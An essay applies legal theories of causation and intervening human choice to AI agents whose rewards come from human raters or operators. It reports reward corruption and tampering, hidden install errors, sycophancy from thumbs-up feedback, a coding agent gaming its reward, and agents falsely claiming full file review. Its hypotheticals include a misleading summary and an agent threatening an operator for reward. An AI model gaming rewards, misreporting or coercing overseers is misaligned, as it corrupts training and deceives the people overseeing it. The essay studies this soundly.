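# Human decisions between an AI agent's act and a corrupted reward

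## How a person's decision comes to stand between an agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes the actions that brought high numbers more frequent. In some systems another program computes the number, as when a computer game keeps score. In many others a person supplies it, and the agent can often affect what that person sees, believes or wants when deciding. If a reward supplied this way turns out to be wrong, both an act by the agent and a decision by a person preceded it. Legal philosophers have argued for decades over human cases with the same structure, in which one person acts, another makes a choice, and harm follows.

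### Where the reward comes from

The simplest arrangement is a button. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, took the built-in reward out of the game Tetris, in which a player stacks falling blocks into complete rows, and let a human trainer supply all of it. Instructions for trainers of such an agent, on a University of Texas at Austin page, assign the key "p" to positive reinforcement and "n" to negative; trainers may press several times for a stronger signal, or not at all. Knox and Stone's program built a model of what its trainer would reward and chose the placements with the highest predicted reward. By its third game it cleared about 66 rows on average, when no other learning program in their comparison managed more than five. (Some of the others cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.)

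Developers of large language models mostly use comparisons. A rater, meaning a person whose judgement of an output becomes reward, sees two outputs and picks the better one. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call the dominant paradigm, although developers now also write explicit scoring criteria and have AI judges apply them. The standard mathematical model of the rater, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, present it, is

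P(rater picks A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))).

Here G is the value the rater places on each output, β measures how reliably the rater picks the more valuable one, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. Because σ is invertible, developers can estimate differences in value from how often the rater chooses each output, then train the agent to score well on those estimates. A single click therefore affects the agent only as one observation among many.

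Some of the people who produce reward probably never think of themselves as raters. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Cursor releases a version to users, turns their responses into reward signals, and can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours. An operator, at the other extreme, can issue reward directly, for example by pressing a button, and knows exactly what the button does.

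### When a reward is corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers intended, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In each situation, a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and the two are equal when nothing has gone wrong. In the paper's boat-racing example, the agent kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned a high observed reward, but its true reward was close to zero because it lost every race. The paper also lists human sources of corruption: a supervisor may be deceived or inappropriately influenced.

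A corrupted reward is a recorded reward that differs from the one the intended standard would have given, whatever caused the difference. For example, a tired rater corrupts the reward by clicking on the wrong output, even if the agent did nothing to cause the mistake.

The definition needs a standard that is independent of the person's actual decision, and Knox and Stone's Tetris setup has none. They count behaviour as correct if and only if the trainer deems it correct, so a trainer whom the agent had tricked into pressing "p" would still have issued a correct reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) offers a standard for a personal assistant program. It defines the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to idealized preferences, as these stood before any manipulation, and corruption as the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports. This helps, but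 anyone applying it must already know which influences count as manipulation. The problem mostly goes away with a plainer standard, such as "the software passes all its tests".

Much corruption arises because raters see only part of the work. Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software for a user. The installation fails, and the agent can have the computer discard the error messages. The user then sees a clean log and cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the system alone. If the user reads clean logs optimistically, the hidden failure gets a better rating than the visible one, and training on such ratings produces an agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues also mention an older experiment in which evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects anecdotes from researchers,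 including further cases of algorithms getting past human oversight in physical manipulation tasks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate a result of Lang and colleagues that shows how large the raters' mistake has to be. Write J for the average reward an ideal evaluator would give an agent after seeing everything, and J_obs for the average reward it gets from raters with a partial view. The evaluation error is E = J_obs − J. Let H be the best agent by the ideal standard and A the agent that raters score highest, and suppose A is not also best by the ideal standard. Then

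E(A) − E(H) ≥ J(H) − J(A).

Raters score A at least as high as H, so J_obs(A) ≥ J_obs(H). Writing each J_obs as J + E and rearranging gives the inequality. If an honest agent deserves 0.8 and gets 0.8, an agent that deserves only 0.6 needs at least 0.2 of undeserved reward to score as high. The inequality holds whether the agent distorted the raters' judgement or happened on a blind spot they already had.

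### Why it matters whether the agent caused it

Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. When the influence works through the people who give feedback, researchers call it feedback tampering, a term that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies to influence on how a reward function learns from people. Using either term means making a causal claim about the agent, and Kumar and colleagues found this difficult even without people involved. In their simulated rooms, a pair of blocks stores the reward as the distance between them, so an agent that carries a block away changes its own reward. They could measure the corruption exactly by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value the agent later read, but they had no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that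 merely fails to keep the blocks in working order. When a person takes the place of the blocks, even the measurement becomes doubtful, because there is no record of the verdict the person would have given without the agent's influence.

Causation also matters in deciding whom to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. One could blame the users who clicked, the model that flattered them, or the company that decided how much the clicks counted. The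 company wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That seems right in this case, because the users were reporting what they liked and it was not their job to guard the model's training.

Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because they had been discarding such examples and so never gave it a bad reward for them. They began counting the broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users often need such questions, so a blanket penalty would have done damage, and the developers instead adjusted the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing. The developers could fix both faults by rewriting their own rules, but a false reward that depends on a person's decision is harder to deal with. Penalising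 an agent for a message that had nothing to do with an operator's false reward teaches it to avoid harmless messages, while failing to penalise a message that did produce the false reward lets the agent keep being rewarded for it.

### The but-for test and the broken chain

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. When a speeding motorist hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg, the speeding is a cause of the injury if the car would have stopped in time at a lawful speed. If the leg would have broken anyway, the speeding is probably not a cause.

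In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré regards the test as a simple and often reliable way of ruling causes out, but he describes two difficulties with it. If two hunters shoot a third person dead at the same instant, neither shot is a cause under the test, since the other would have sufficed. The second difficulty is more relevant to raters. People decide for several reasons at once, and it may be impossible to know whether they would have decided differently without one piece of advice.

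The test is also far too broad. If a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to commit a murder, the murder would not have happened but for the doctor, yet no court would hold the doctor responsible for it. Lawyers therefore add limits, one of which concerns a later act that comes between the first act and the outcome. When such an intervening act relieves the first actor of causal responsibility, lawyers say it has broken the chain.

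A deliberate act aimed at an outcome usually explains it better than the circumstances that made the act possible. Suppose somebody wrongfully blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route along a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, it is natural to attribute the injury to the person who blocked the path, but if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, it is natural to attribute it to the passer-by. Honoré stresses that this difference does not come from a physical gap in the second case, where the events are as continuous as in the first.

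The same holds for a reward button. The agent's message appears on a screen, the operator reads it, thinks, and moves a finger, and the system records a number, with each event leading to the next. Someone who holds that the press broke the chain can accept every physical detail of this sequence, because they are assigning the false reward to the operator instead of the agent. Honoré reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some theorists would rather drop causal language at this stage and ask directly who ought to bear the risk. Asking whether the agent caused the false reward doesn't presuppose that it could stand trial. Under modern law, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be held responsible, but courts still ask what an animal, a vehicle or a fire caused.

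### Five cases

In these five invented cases, an agent does software work and is meant to be rewarded only for finished work that passes every test. In the first two, a rater approves or rejects the work. In the other three, an operator has a reward button.

1. *The honest summary.* The agent finishes the task, every test passes, and its summary reports this accurately. The rater approves.
2. *The misleading summary.* One test fails. The agent's summary leaves the failure out, and the rater, who would have rejected the work on learning of it, approves.
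3. *The requested press.* The task is unfinished and the operator knows it. The agent asks for the reward, without any lie or threat. The operator, who would not have pressed unasked, presses.
4. *The threatened press.* The task is again unfinished, and again the operator knows. The agent says that it will withhold a file the operator needs unless the reward arrives, and the operator, who would not otherwise have done so, presses.
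5. *The independent press.* The task is unfinished. The agent sends a true and routine message, that it has saved its log. The operator opens the console, reads it, and presses the button for a private reason, to make the week's figures look better. Whether the operator would have opened the console that evening anyway, nobody knows.

The honest summary is the only case that ends in an uncorrupted reward, yet its agent influenced the rater as much as the other agents influenced theirs, since a summary is meant to influence the rater. The but-for test does not separate this case from the next three either, because in all four the agent would not have received the reward without what it wrote. In the independent press case, the test gives no result until someone determines what the operator would have done that evening.

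Of the five cases, the misleading summary is the least hypothetical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks with neutral prompts and compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed complete coverage, and in another 27.5% its report left out the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The study had no human raters, so it did not measure how often people approve such reports.

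*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) proposes definitions that cover two of the cases. Withholding information is deceptive if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent and that would be appropriate if something false were true. The rater's approval fits because it would be appropriate if the work had no failures. One way a message can be manipulative is if the person gives the agent what benefits it under threat of a penalty from the agent, which describes the threatened press. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The requested press fits neither, because the operator believes nothing false and has nothing to lose by refusing.

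When a person's decision comes between an agent's act and a false reward, the false reward can be attributed to the agent, the person, or both. H. L. A. Hart and Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain, which would make the operator responsible for the requested press and the independent press. They made an exception for decisions produced by deception or threats, so the agent would remain responsible for the misleading summary and the threatened press. Under the formal definition of reward tampering, the person's decision is another link in the chain, and an agent can influence its reward through it as it can through a block or a wire. On a graded answer, the agent's share of responsibility depends on how hard it pushed and what it aimed at.

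## The view that a free and informed decision breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré set out this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). They thought that courts settle causal questions using the everyday notion of cause, and they tried to state the principles behind it.

### Causes and mere conditions

An arsonist's fire needs oxygen as much as it needs the match, so both pass the but-for test, but hardly anyone would call the oxygen a cause. Hart and Honoré called it a mere condition, and much of their book is about how people tell causes and conditions apart. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, condenses their long, heavily qualified answer into three requirements. A cause must be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal. An abnormal condition must be abnormal from the point of view of whoever is asking. Finally, no later voluntary act or abnormal event may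 have stopped it from counting as the cause.

Hart and Honoré use a famine in India to show that the cause people name can depend on their point of view. A peasant may name the drought, while a world food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. Lipton thinks the peasant is comparing the famine year with years without drought, while the authority is comparing India with countries that had reserves. The same can happen with a false reward. In the independent press case, a manager who asks why this operator's agents get false rewards when other operators' agents don't will name the operator. An engineer who asks why the reward arrived that evening, and not the evening before, might name the log message.

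When a person stands between an agent and its reward, the important requirement is that nothing later defeats the cause. In Hart and Honoré's example, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are about to flicker out, B, who has no connection with A, deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré hold that B caused the forest fire and A did not, even if A wanted the forest to burn. A second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of responsibility if the second "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and the two are not acting together.

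Some later acts do not break the chain. If I leave my car unlocked overnight in a city where thieves are known to try the doors, and one steals it, my carelessness is still a cause of the theft, because I provided an opportunity that people commonly exploit. This exception could matter for reward buttons. Suppose it were common knowledge at a company that operators press the button whenever a log message brings them to the console. An agent's log message would then be much like the unlocked car, and the operator's free choice would not stop the message from counting as a cause.

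### Why a person's choice should count for so much

Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for a new intervening act. Glanville Williams, a professor of criminal law, defended the idea in *Finis for Novus Actus?* (1989). Under his autonomy doctrine, responsibility for a result rests with the last person to make a free choice about it, along with any accomplices. The alternative, which he calls extreme, would give everyone a duty to act so that others are not led to cause harm. I may give you reasons to do something, urge you to do it, and make it much more likely that you will, but in Williams's view I do not cause you to do it in the way that I cause a kettle to boil by putting it on the stove.

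Williams's claim is about whose act we should take the false reward to be, not about how minds work. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical reassessment of the doctrine, he accepted that scientists can and do study the causes of human behaviour, and that judges may consider those causes in sentencing. An experiment in which an agent's requests doubled the number of false presses would therefore not refute him.

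*Novus Actus and Beyond* traces the doctrine to philosophers who held that one act cannot be the doing of two people, because a person's act is controlled either by their own will or by someone else's. On this view, if the operator chose to press the button, the press is attributable only to the operator and not to the agent. Much depends on this all-or-nothing step, which is open to doubt. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, for one, saw nothing mysterious in causing someone else's voluntary action.

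Honoré defends the view differently in his older entry on causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A student who passes an examination could not have done so without parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If they all caused the pass in the same sense as the student did, the student would have to share the success equally with them, and little would be distinctively anyone's own. Honoré thinks that attributing only a limited range of successes and failures to each person fosters a sense of personal identity.

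An AI agent may have no such sense to protect, but the people in the chain do. An operator who is told that the agent made them press the button loses ownership of that decision and might reasonably object, though they might also be relieved. The argument therefore gives a reason to take operators seriously as decision-makers, even if one doubts that it gives any reason to be fair to the agent.

Critics reply that the best explanation of an outcome may be a poor guide to who should be held responsible for it. Honoré reports the worry that in civil law his criteria could make someone liable for enormous losses after a moment's carelessness. In a training system, the operator's press may well be the best explanation of a false reward, even though developers most need to change the agent's behaviour.

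### The prepared syringe

*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, gives the agreed facts of the leading English case. In September 1996, Simon Kennedy visited a hostel room where Marco Bosque was drinking with a friend. Bosque asked for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care that he did not go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and gave him a syringe ready for injection. Bosque injected himself, handed back the empty syringe, and died after Kennedy had left.

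A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The charge required an unlawful act that caused the death. Supplying heroin is unlawful, but Bosque had injected it himself. After upholding the conviction, the Court of Appeal asked the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, when it is appropriate to convict a supplier of manslaughter if the other person freely and voluntarily takes the drug and dies of it. The Court of Appeal's *Burgess, R. v* (2008) records the reply: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never."

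Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), reasoned that the criminal law generally assumes free will. It makes exceptions for the young, the vulnerable, and people acting under duress, deception or mistake, but nobody had argued that any of these applied to Bosque. Lord Bingham quoted Williams's kettle and Hart and Honoré's rule, and called the principle fundamental. The prosecution's remaining argument was that Kennedy had "administered" the heroin by preparing the syringe and handing it over for immediate use. Lord Bingham answered that the statute distinguishes a poison that one person administers to another from a poison that a person takes, and that the same dose cannot ordinarily be both. He concluded that the injection was Bosque's own act, because Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing.

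The Lords applied this even where the helper was physically involved. In *Rogers*, an earlier case, a man had held his belt round a friend's arm as a tourniquet while the friend injected himself, and the Lords held that his manslaughter conviction had been a mistake. But Lord Bingham allowed that two people might sometimes administer an injection together. Jeffrey Byram had filled the syringe, found the vein and laid the needle against his friend's skin, and by his account the friend then pressed the plunger. A few months after the Lords' ruling, the Court of Appeal thought that a jury could have convicted Byram, but it quashed his conviction because he had pleaded guilty under the old understanding of the law. An agent with control of an operator's screen could come about as close as Byram did if it opened the reward console and moved the pointer to the button before asking the operator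 to click.

English courts still use the test. In the case of a man who sold a diet drug to a woman who died after taking it, the Court of Appeal (2021) said that he had only "set the scene" for her choice if her decision to take it was fully free, voluntary and informed, or might have been. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) again treated "free, deliberate and informed" as the test of a voluntary act. The words "or might have been" give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, because a wrongful conviction is a serious injustice. That reasoning does not obviously carry over to training. Developers who are unsure whether an operator chose freely have less reason to favour the agent, since a mistake may teach it to pressure people.

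### Seven conditions and the independent press

The phrase "free, deliberate and informed" leaves much to interpretation. The legal philosopher Michael Moore gives a more detailed test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 entry on causation in the law, where he summarises in seven conditions when Anglo-American courts let a later human act break the chain. Each condition appears below with its application to the independent press.

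1. The person acts after the defendant, and so is not simply a joint cause of the harm. The operator pressed the button after the agent had sent its message.
2. The person's act is causally significant for the harm. The press issued the false reward.
3. The person acts independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. The operator wanted better figures, and a message about a saved log gives nobody a reason to want that. At most it brought the operator to the console.
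4. The person is highly culpable in bringing about the harm, which usually means acting intentionally and sometimes recklessly, but never just negligently. The operator meant to issue a reward for reasons unrelated to the work. If they knew that the task was unfinished, they corrected nothing and falsified the record on purpose. If they never looked, they were at least reckless.
5. The person's movements are voluntary in the narrow sense, so that the act is not a reflex or something done asleep or under hypnosis. The operator moved the finger deliberately.
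6. Nobody has coerced the person by threats, and neither natural necessity nor a legal duty has forced the choice. Nothing of the kind was present.
7. The person is a responsible agent, as opposed to someone very young, insane or very drunk. Nothing in the case suggests otherwise.

All seven conditions hold, so the chain breaks and the false reward is attributed to the operator. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the operator would have opened the console that evening anyway, which nobody knows. If they would have, the message was not even a but-for cause, and if they would not have, it was a but-for cause but the operator's press broke the chain. The agent did not cause the false reward in either case. This makes the view considerably more attractive to a developer who has thousands of logged rewards and no way of rerunning them.

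Moore asks about motive and not just about influence. This matters if the agent sends a request instead of the routine message, because the operator's reason for pressing may then come from the agent, and the press would no longer clearly meet the third condition. Williams holds that urging somebody to act is not causing the act, and so would still say that the press was the operator's alone.

Breaking the chain does not clear the first actor of all responsibility. Moore describes a man who places a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that it will almost certainly kill a guard, and lights the fuse. The fuse goes out, and a stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion. Under the standard doctrine, the man did not legally cause the guard's death. Williams notes that when an intervening act relieves someone who meant to kill of liability for the death, a court can still convict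 that person of an attempt and punish it as severely as the completed crime. Likewise, a developer who attributes a false reward to the operator can still correct an agent that was trying to get a false reward.

### Where courts do not follow the rule

Some well-known cases conflict with the view that free, deliberate and informed acts always break the chain. In June 1980 David Pagett took his pregnant 16-year-old former girlfriend, Gail Kinchen, from a friend's flat at gunpoint. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Pagett* (1983), he later pushed her in front of him up a dark staircase and fired at two police officers, who fired back. Their bullets killed her, and a jury convicted Pagett of manslaughter. On appeal, Lord Justice Goff said that a defendant's act need only contribute significantly to the death. According to the summary in *Pagett, Regina v*, he counted an act as intervening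 only if it was "so independent" of the defendant's that it excluded the defendant as a cause.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the officers' shots cannot plausibly be called unfree, undeliberate or uninformed, since they were voluntary and culpable enough to support civil liability for negligence. Replying that people defending themselves do not act freely gives "free" a much narrower meaning than it had for Bosque. Moore's conditions handle the case better, because the officers fired instinctively and were negligent at worst, and Moore does not let negligent acts break the chain.

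The courts have been just as uneven with victims. In *Roberts* (1971), a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's advances, and the court held the driver responsible because her reaction was foreseeable. A sufficiently "daft" reaction would have broken the chain. That exception is odd if the rule is about autonomy, since a panicked leap is less free and deliberate than most decisions. In *Blaue* (1975), a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. Her decision was considered and informed, but the court still held the attacker responsible for her death. Lord Justice Lawton said that violent people must take their victims as they find them, which means "the whole man, not just the physical man".

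Cherkassky, in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter* (2008), compares *Kennedy* with these cases and concludes that the Lords ignored foreseeability. Someone who hands a filled syringe to a person who has just asked for heroin can expect them to inject it. If foreseeable reactions preserve the chain in *Roberts*, they should have preserved it in *Kennedy*, where she also thinks the two men were working together in an ordinary sense. She finds the opposite mistake in *Empress Car* (1998), where a trespasser opened the tap on a company's diesel tank and the fuel ran into a river. The Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, although Cherkassky regards the trespasser's act as unforeseeable. Her criticism of *Kennedy* is strong if foreseeability is the right test. Williams and Lord Bingham would answer that a predictable choice is still a choice, and that someone can predict it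 without causing it.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* suggests that the likely difference between the cases is whether the defendant forced the other person to respond, which may reconcile them. The driver in *Roberts* and the attacker in *Blaue* each left the victim no choice but to react somehow, whereas Bosque could have put the syringe down. Among the five cases, this test separates the threatened press, in which the operator must either pay or lose a file, from the independent press, in which the operator could have closed the console. Raters are harder to classify, because their job requires them to respond to every output they see. But the developer put them in that position, and an agent does not force them to respond by submitting its work.

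It is disputed whether the act was free even in *Kennedy*. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it strange to present an addict who craves the next dose as a model of free and informed choice, when philosophers use the addict as a standard example of someone whose desires have taken control. The Lords could reply that nobody had argued the point. A court that treated every regular user as unfree would also deny many adults the standing to make their own decisions, which Lord Bingham wanted to avoid. Still, "free" here seems to mean little more than that nobody was forcing Bosque. Moore's seven conditions raise a further difficulty. Bosque had been drinking and did not intend to die, and it is doubtful whether he was highly culpable in his own death, so applying the conditions strictly might have left the chain intact.

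### The reward an agent deserves

The rule has a more serious problem with the honest summary, where the rater approves finished work. Nobody has pressured the rater or hidden anything, so the approval is about as free, deliberate and informed as approvals get. If every such act broke the chain, only the rater would have caused the reward, even though the agent did the work. Since deception and threats leave the chain intact, an agent that used them on its rater would still have caused its reward, so agents could cause only the rewards they should not have received.

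The same problem arises in Honoré's example of the student. An examiner reads the student's answers and freely decides on a mark, acting after the student just as B acts after A in the forest. If an outcome belongs to whoever made the later free choice, the pass is the examiner's achievement, and the rule denies the student the success that Honoré wanted to protect.

A defender of the rule could restrict it to harms. Honoré does say that lawyers, unlike historians and moralists, are not concerned with responsibility for good outcomes. But his argument from identity is about achievements as well as failures, so the defender could no longer rely on all of that argument.

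It is more promising to apply the rule in detail. Hart and Honoré speak of someone who intends to exploit a situation, and Moore requires high culpability. A rater who approves good work is neither exploiting the agent nor doing anything wrong, so the approval is not an intervening act and the agent keeps its reward. This is the right result, but whether the rater's decision broke the chain now depends on whether the reward was deserved. Someone must settle that before saying who caused the reward, and where nobody can say what the right verdict would have been, the causal question cannot be answered either.

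Hart and Honoré answer that people's actions can be connected in more than one way. In a passage from their book quoted in *Finis for Novus Actus?*, they write that someone who induces a crime through threats, lies or authority can be said to cause the other person to act. With bribes or disinterested advice, the other person acts only "in consequence of" what the instigator did, which they call a different variety of causal connection. Williams thought it would be clearer to say that the instigator may cause the crime in fact in both cases, but that the law imputes it to the instigator only where there were threats, lies or authority. Honoré also recognizes the weaker relation in his encyclopedia entry, and adds that courts often hold people responsible for advising, encouraging or helping others, even where it would be unnatural to say that they caused what the others did.

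So the rater in the honest summary approves in consequence of the agent's work and its accurate report. This connects the agent to its reward while leaving the decision with the rater. As a description of how reasons work between people, this seems right to me, as it does to Hart and Honoré's defenders. But the operator in the requested press also acts in consequence of what the agent wrote, so the weaker relation connects that agent to its undeserved reward just as firmly. The two cases differ in whether the reward matches the work, which the relation does not capture. A developer who wants to reinforce the first agent and correct the second also needs the intended standard.

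Lipton would give up more of the original rule. In his view, a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of the outcome and mark a difference between what happened and some relevant alternative. He doubts that free choices always defeat earlier causes. Hart and Honoré discuss a defendant who left a lift shaft unguarded. A boy posing as the lift operator then invited someone to step into it. Hart and Honoré hold that the boy's act relieves the defendant. Lipton agrees that we would blame the boy, but thinks leaving the shaft open could still be a cause of the injury, especially if the boy would not have found another way to do harm.

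Lipton's test handles the honest summary without any special relation, because work that passes every test makes approval much more likely. The independent press is a harder case. When Lipton judges whether an act made an outcome more likely, he holds fixed everything that was already true when the act occurred, however abnormal, and normally leaves out abnormal things that happened independently afterwards. If the operator decided to inflate the figures only after reading the log message, the message did not make a false reward more likely. If the operator had been planning it all week and needed only a reason to open the console, the message may have made a false reward much more likely, in which case an agent that sent only a true, routine notice would have helped to cause it.

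## The exception for people who were deceived or pressured

A person's decision can relieve an agent of responsibility for a false reward only if the decision is informed and free. In the misleading summary case, the rater means to approve work that passes its tests but approves work that fails one, so the approval is not informed. In the threatened press case, the operator knows what the button will reward, but the agent has arranged for a file to be lost if the operator refuses, so the press is not free. Under the manipulation exception, a decision that results from deception, threats or similar means does not break the chain from the agent's act to the reward.

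Even Williams, who thought that the last free choice settles responsibility, made an exception for people who were deceived or pressured. In a passage that *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes, he says that a later actor replaces an earlier one as the responsible person only if the later actor fully understands the act and the earlier actor has not frightened or pressured them into it. Almost nobody would meet this test if it were taken literally, since few people know everything about what they are doing and most work under some pressure. The hard part is deciding how much ignorance or pressure is enough for the exception to apply.

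### Threats, bribes and pressure

Hart and Honoré group bribes with disinterested advice, and separate both from threats, lies and authority. The distinction has little to do with wickedness. An official who turns down a bribe is no worse off than before, because the briber only added an option, whereas a threat removes the option of carrying on as before.

An agent's message that it will hand over a file if the operator presses the button can be a threat or a bribe. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Coercion* (1969), counted a proposal as a threat if it would leave the person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and as an offer if it would leave them better off. The message is therefore a threat if the file is the operator's own and the agent would ordinarily hand it over. If the file is extra work that nobody asked for, the message is a bribe, and on Hart and Honoré's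 view the press is the operator's own act. Nozick saw that "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. An operator who has received an unrequested daily digest for months would probably feel its withdrawal as a threat, although the agent never owed it.

An agent rarely has authority over its operator, but it can pass off its own request as an instruction from the operator's manager. If the operator complies, their decision doesn't break the chain from the agent's act to the corrupted reward, both because they were deceived and because they were acting under the manager's apparent authority.

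Pressure can also come without a threat or demand. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *Wallace* (2018), in which a woman poured acid over her sleeping former lover. His wounds did not heal, he was in constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer for murder, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury should decide whether suicide had been a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack. The jury convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

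*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the man's decision belonged at least as much to his attacker as to him, even though it was deliberate and well informed and nobody was telling him to make it. He had clung to life while he had any hope of recovery, and the attack had destroyed that hope. If this argument is right, an agent could pressure an operator without sending any message. For example, it could let a backlog grow until pressing the button was the only tolerable way to clear it.

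### The innocent agent

English criminal lawyers call a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an innocent agent. ("Agent" here means a human being, not a program.) The textbook case is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her to give it every night as medicine. If the nurse had obeyed and the baby had died, the mother would plainly have been guilty of murder. The nurse would have given the dose deliberately, but without knowing what it was.

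The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the boy's act as though the mother had given the poison herself, and upheld the mother's murder conviction. The boy understood too little for his act to count as a decision that could break the chain of causation.

The woman whom the mother deceived did nothing, and the death came about in a way that nobody had planned. Williams thought that people who meant to bring about a result should not be let off because it happened in an unforeseeable way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* supports this view by arguing that the foreseeability test exists to protect people who had no reason to expect the result, while someone who is aiming at the result already has every reason not to act.

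The same can happen when a misleading summary reaches the wrong reader. The agent may have written it for a rater who is off duty, and a script may instead approve any work whose summary lists no failures. The script understands no more than the boy did, so its approval does not break the chain. If the agent wrote the summary to win approval, the unplanned route makes no difference. If the agent left the failure out by accident, Williams's point about intention does not apply, and the question is whether such an approval was foreseeable, which it probably was.

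### Benjamin Field and the whisky

In *Michael*, neither the nurse nor her son knew what was in the bottle. In Benjamin Field's case, the man who drank did know, and the English courts disagreed for years about whether his knowledge was enough to rule out the exception.

The facts come mainly from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Field v Regina* (2021). Peter Farquhar was a retired English teacher and novelist who still lectured at the University of Buckingham. Field, a student there in his early twenties, began to seduce him in 2012, moved in with him in 2013 and proposed a betrothal ceremony in 2014. Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour. Field later admitted that he had lied about his feelings in the hope of inheriting, and that he had drugged Farquhar and "gaslighted" him (made him doubt his own mind).

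In October 2015 Farquhar's cleaner found him dead on his sofa, aged 69, next to a bottle of 60% whisky. He probably died from the combination of the whisky and Dalmane, a sedative prescribed for his insomnia. His body contained no more than an ordinary dose of the sedative, and there was no direct evidence of how he came to take it. Field denied murder and said he had left the bottle out to tempt Farquhar and then gone. The prosecution said he had stayed and either given Farquhar the whisky, the sedative or both, or smothered him.

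The judge told the jurors that if Field had given Farquhar drink in order to kill him, they could treat the giving as a cause of death even if Farquhar had agreed to drink, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant the drink to kill him. When the jurors asked for clarification, the judge explained that if Farquhar had known this, his own decision would have been the only legal cause of his death. The jurors convicted Field in 2019.

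On appeal, Field's barrister, David Jeremy, accepted that a man who drinks from a glass without knowing it contains cyanide has not made an informed decision. He argued that ignorance matters only when it concerns the nature of the act and its risks, and Farquhar knew he was drinking strong whisky. But Jeremy also conceded that a hidden intention can matter. His example was a false friend who persuades a weak swimmer to go into the water by promising to help if anything goes wrong, while secretly meaning to let them drown. The swimmer is then in more danger than they realise.

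The Court of Appeal based its 2021 judgment on this concession. It reasoned that Farquhar believed he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him, when Field wanted him dead and would not have called for help. It concluded that Field's hidden purpose had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing, and upheld the conviction.

*Novus Actus and Beyond*, which appeared later that year, objected that the two cases are not alike. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but people do not usually drink in company because they want emergency help on hand. Farquhar might well have refused a drink from somebody he knew wanted it to kill him, because such company is unpleasant or because the discovery had reminded him of the dangers of drinking. Neither reason would show that he had misunderstood the whisky. *Novus Actus and Beyond* nevertheless argues that there were good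 grounds for holding Field responsible. Over a long period, Field had undermined Farquhar's trust in his own mind and given him reasons to seek escape in alcohol, so the drinking reflected Farquhar's own tastes less than it normally would have.

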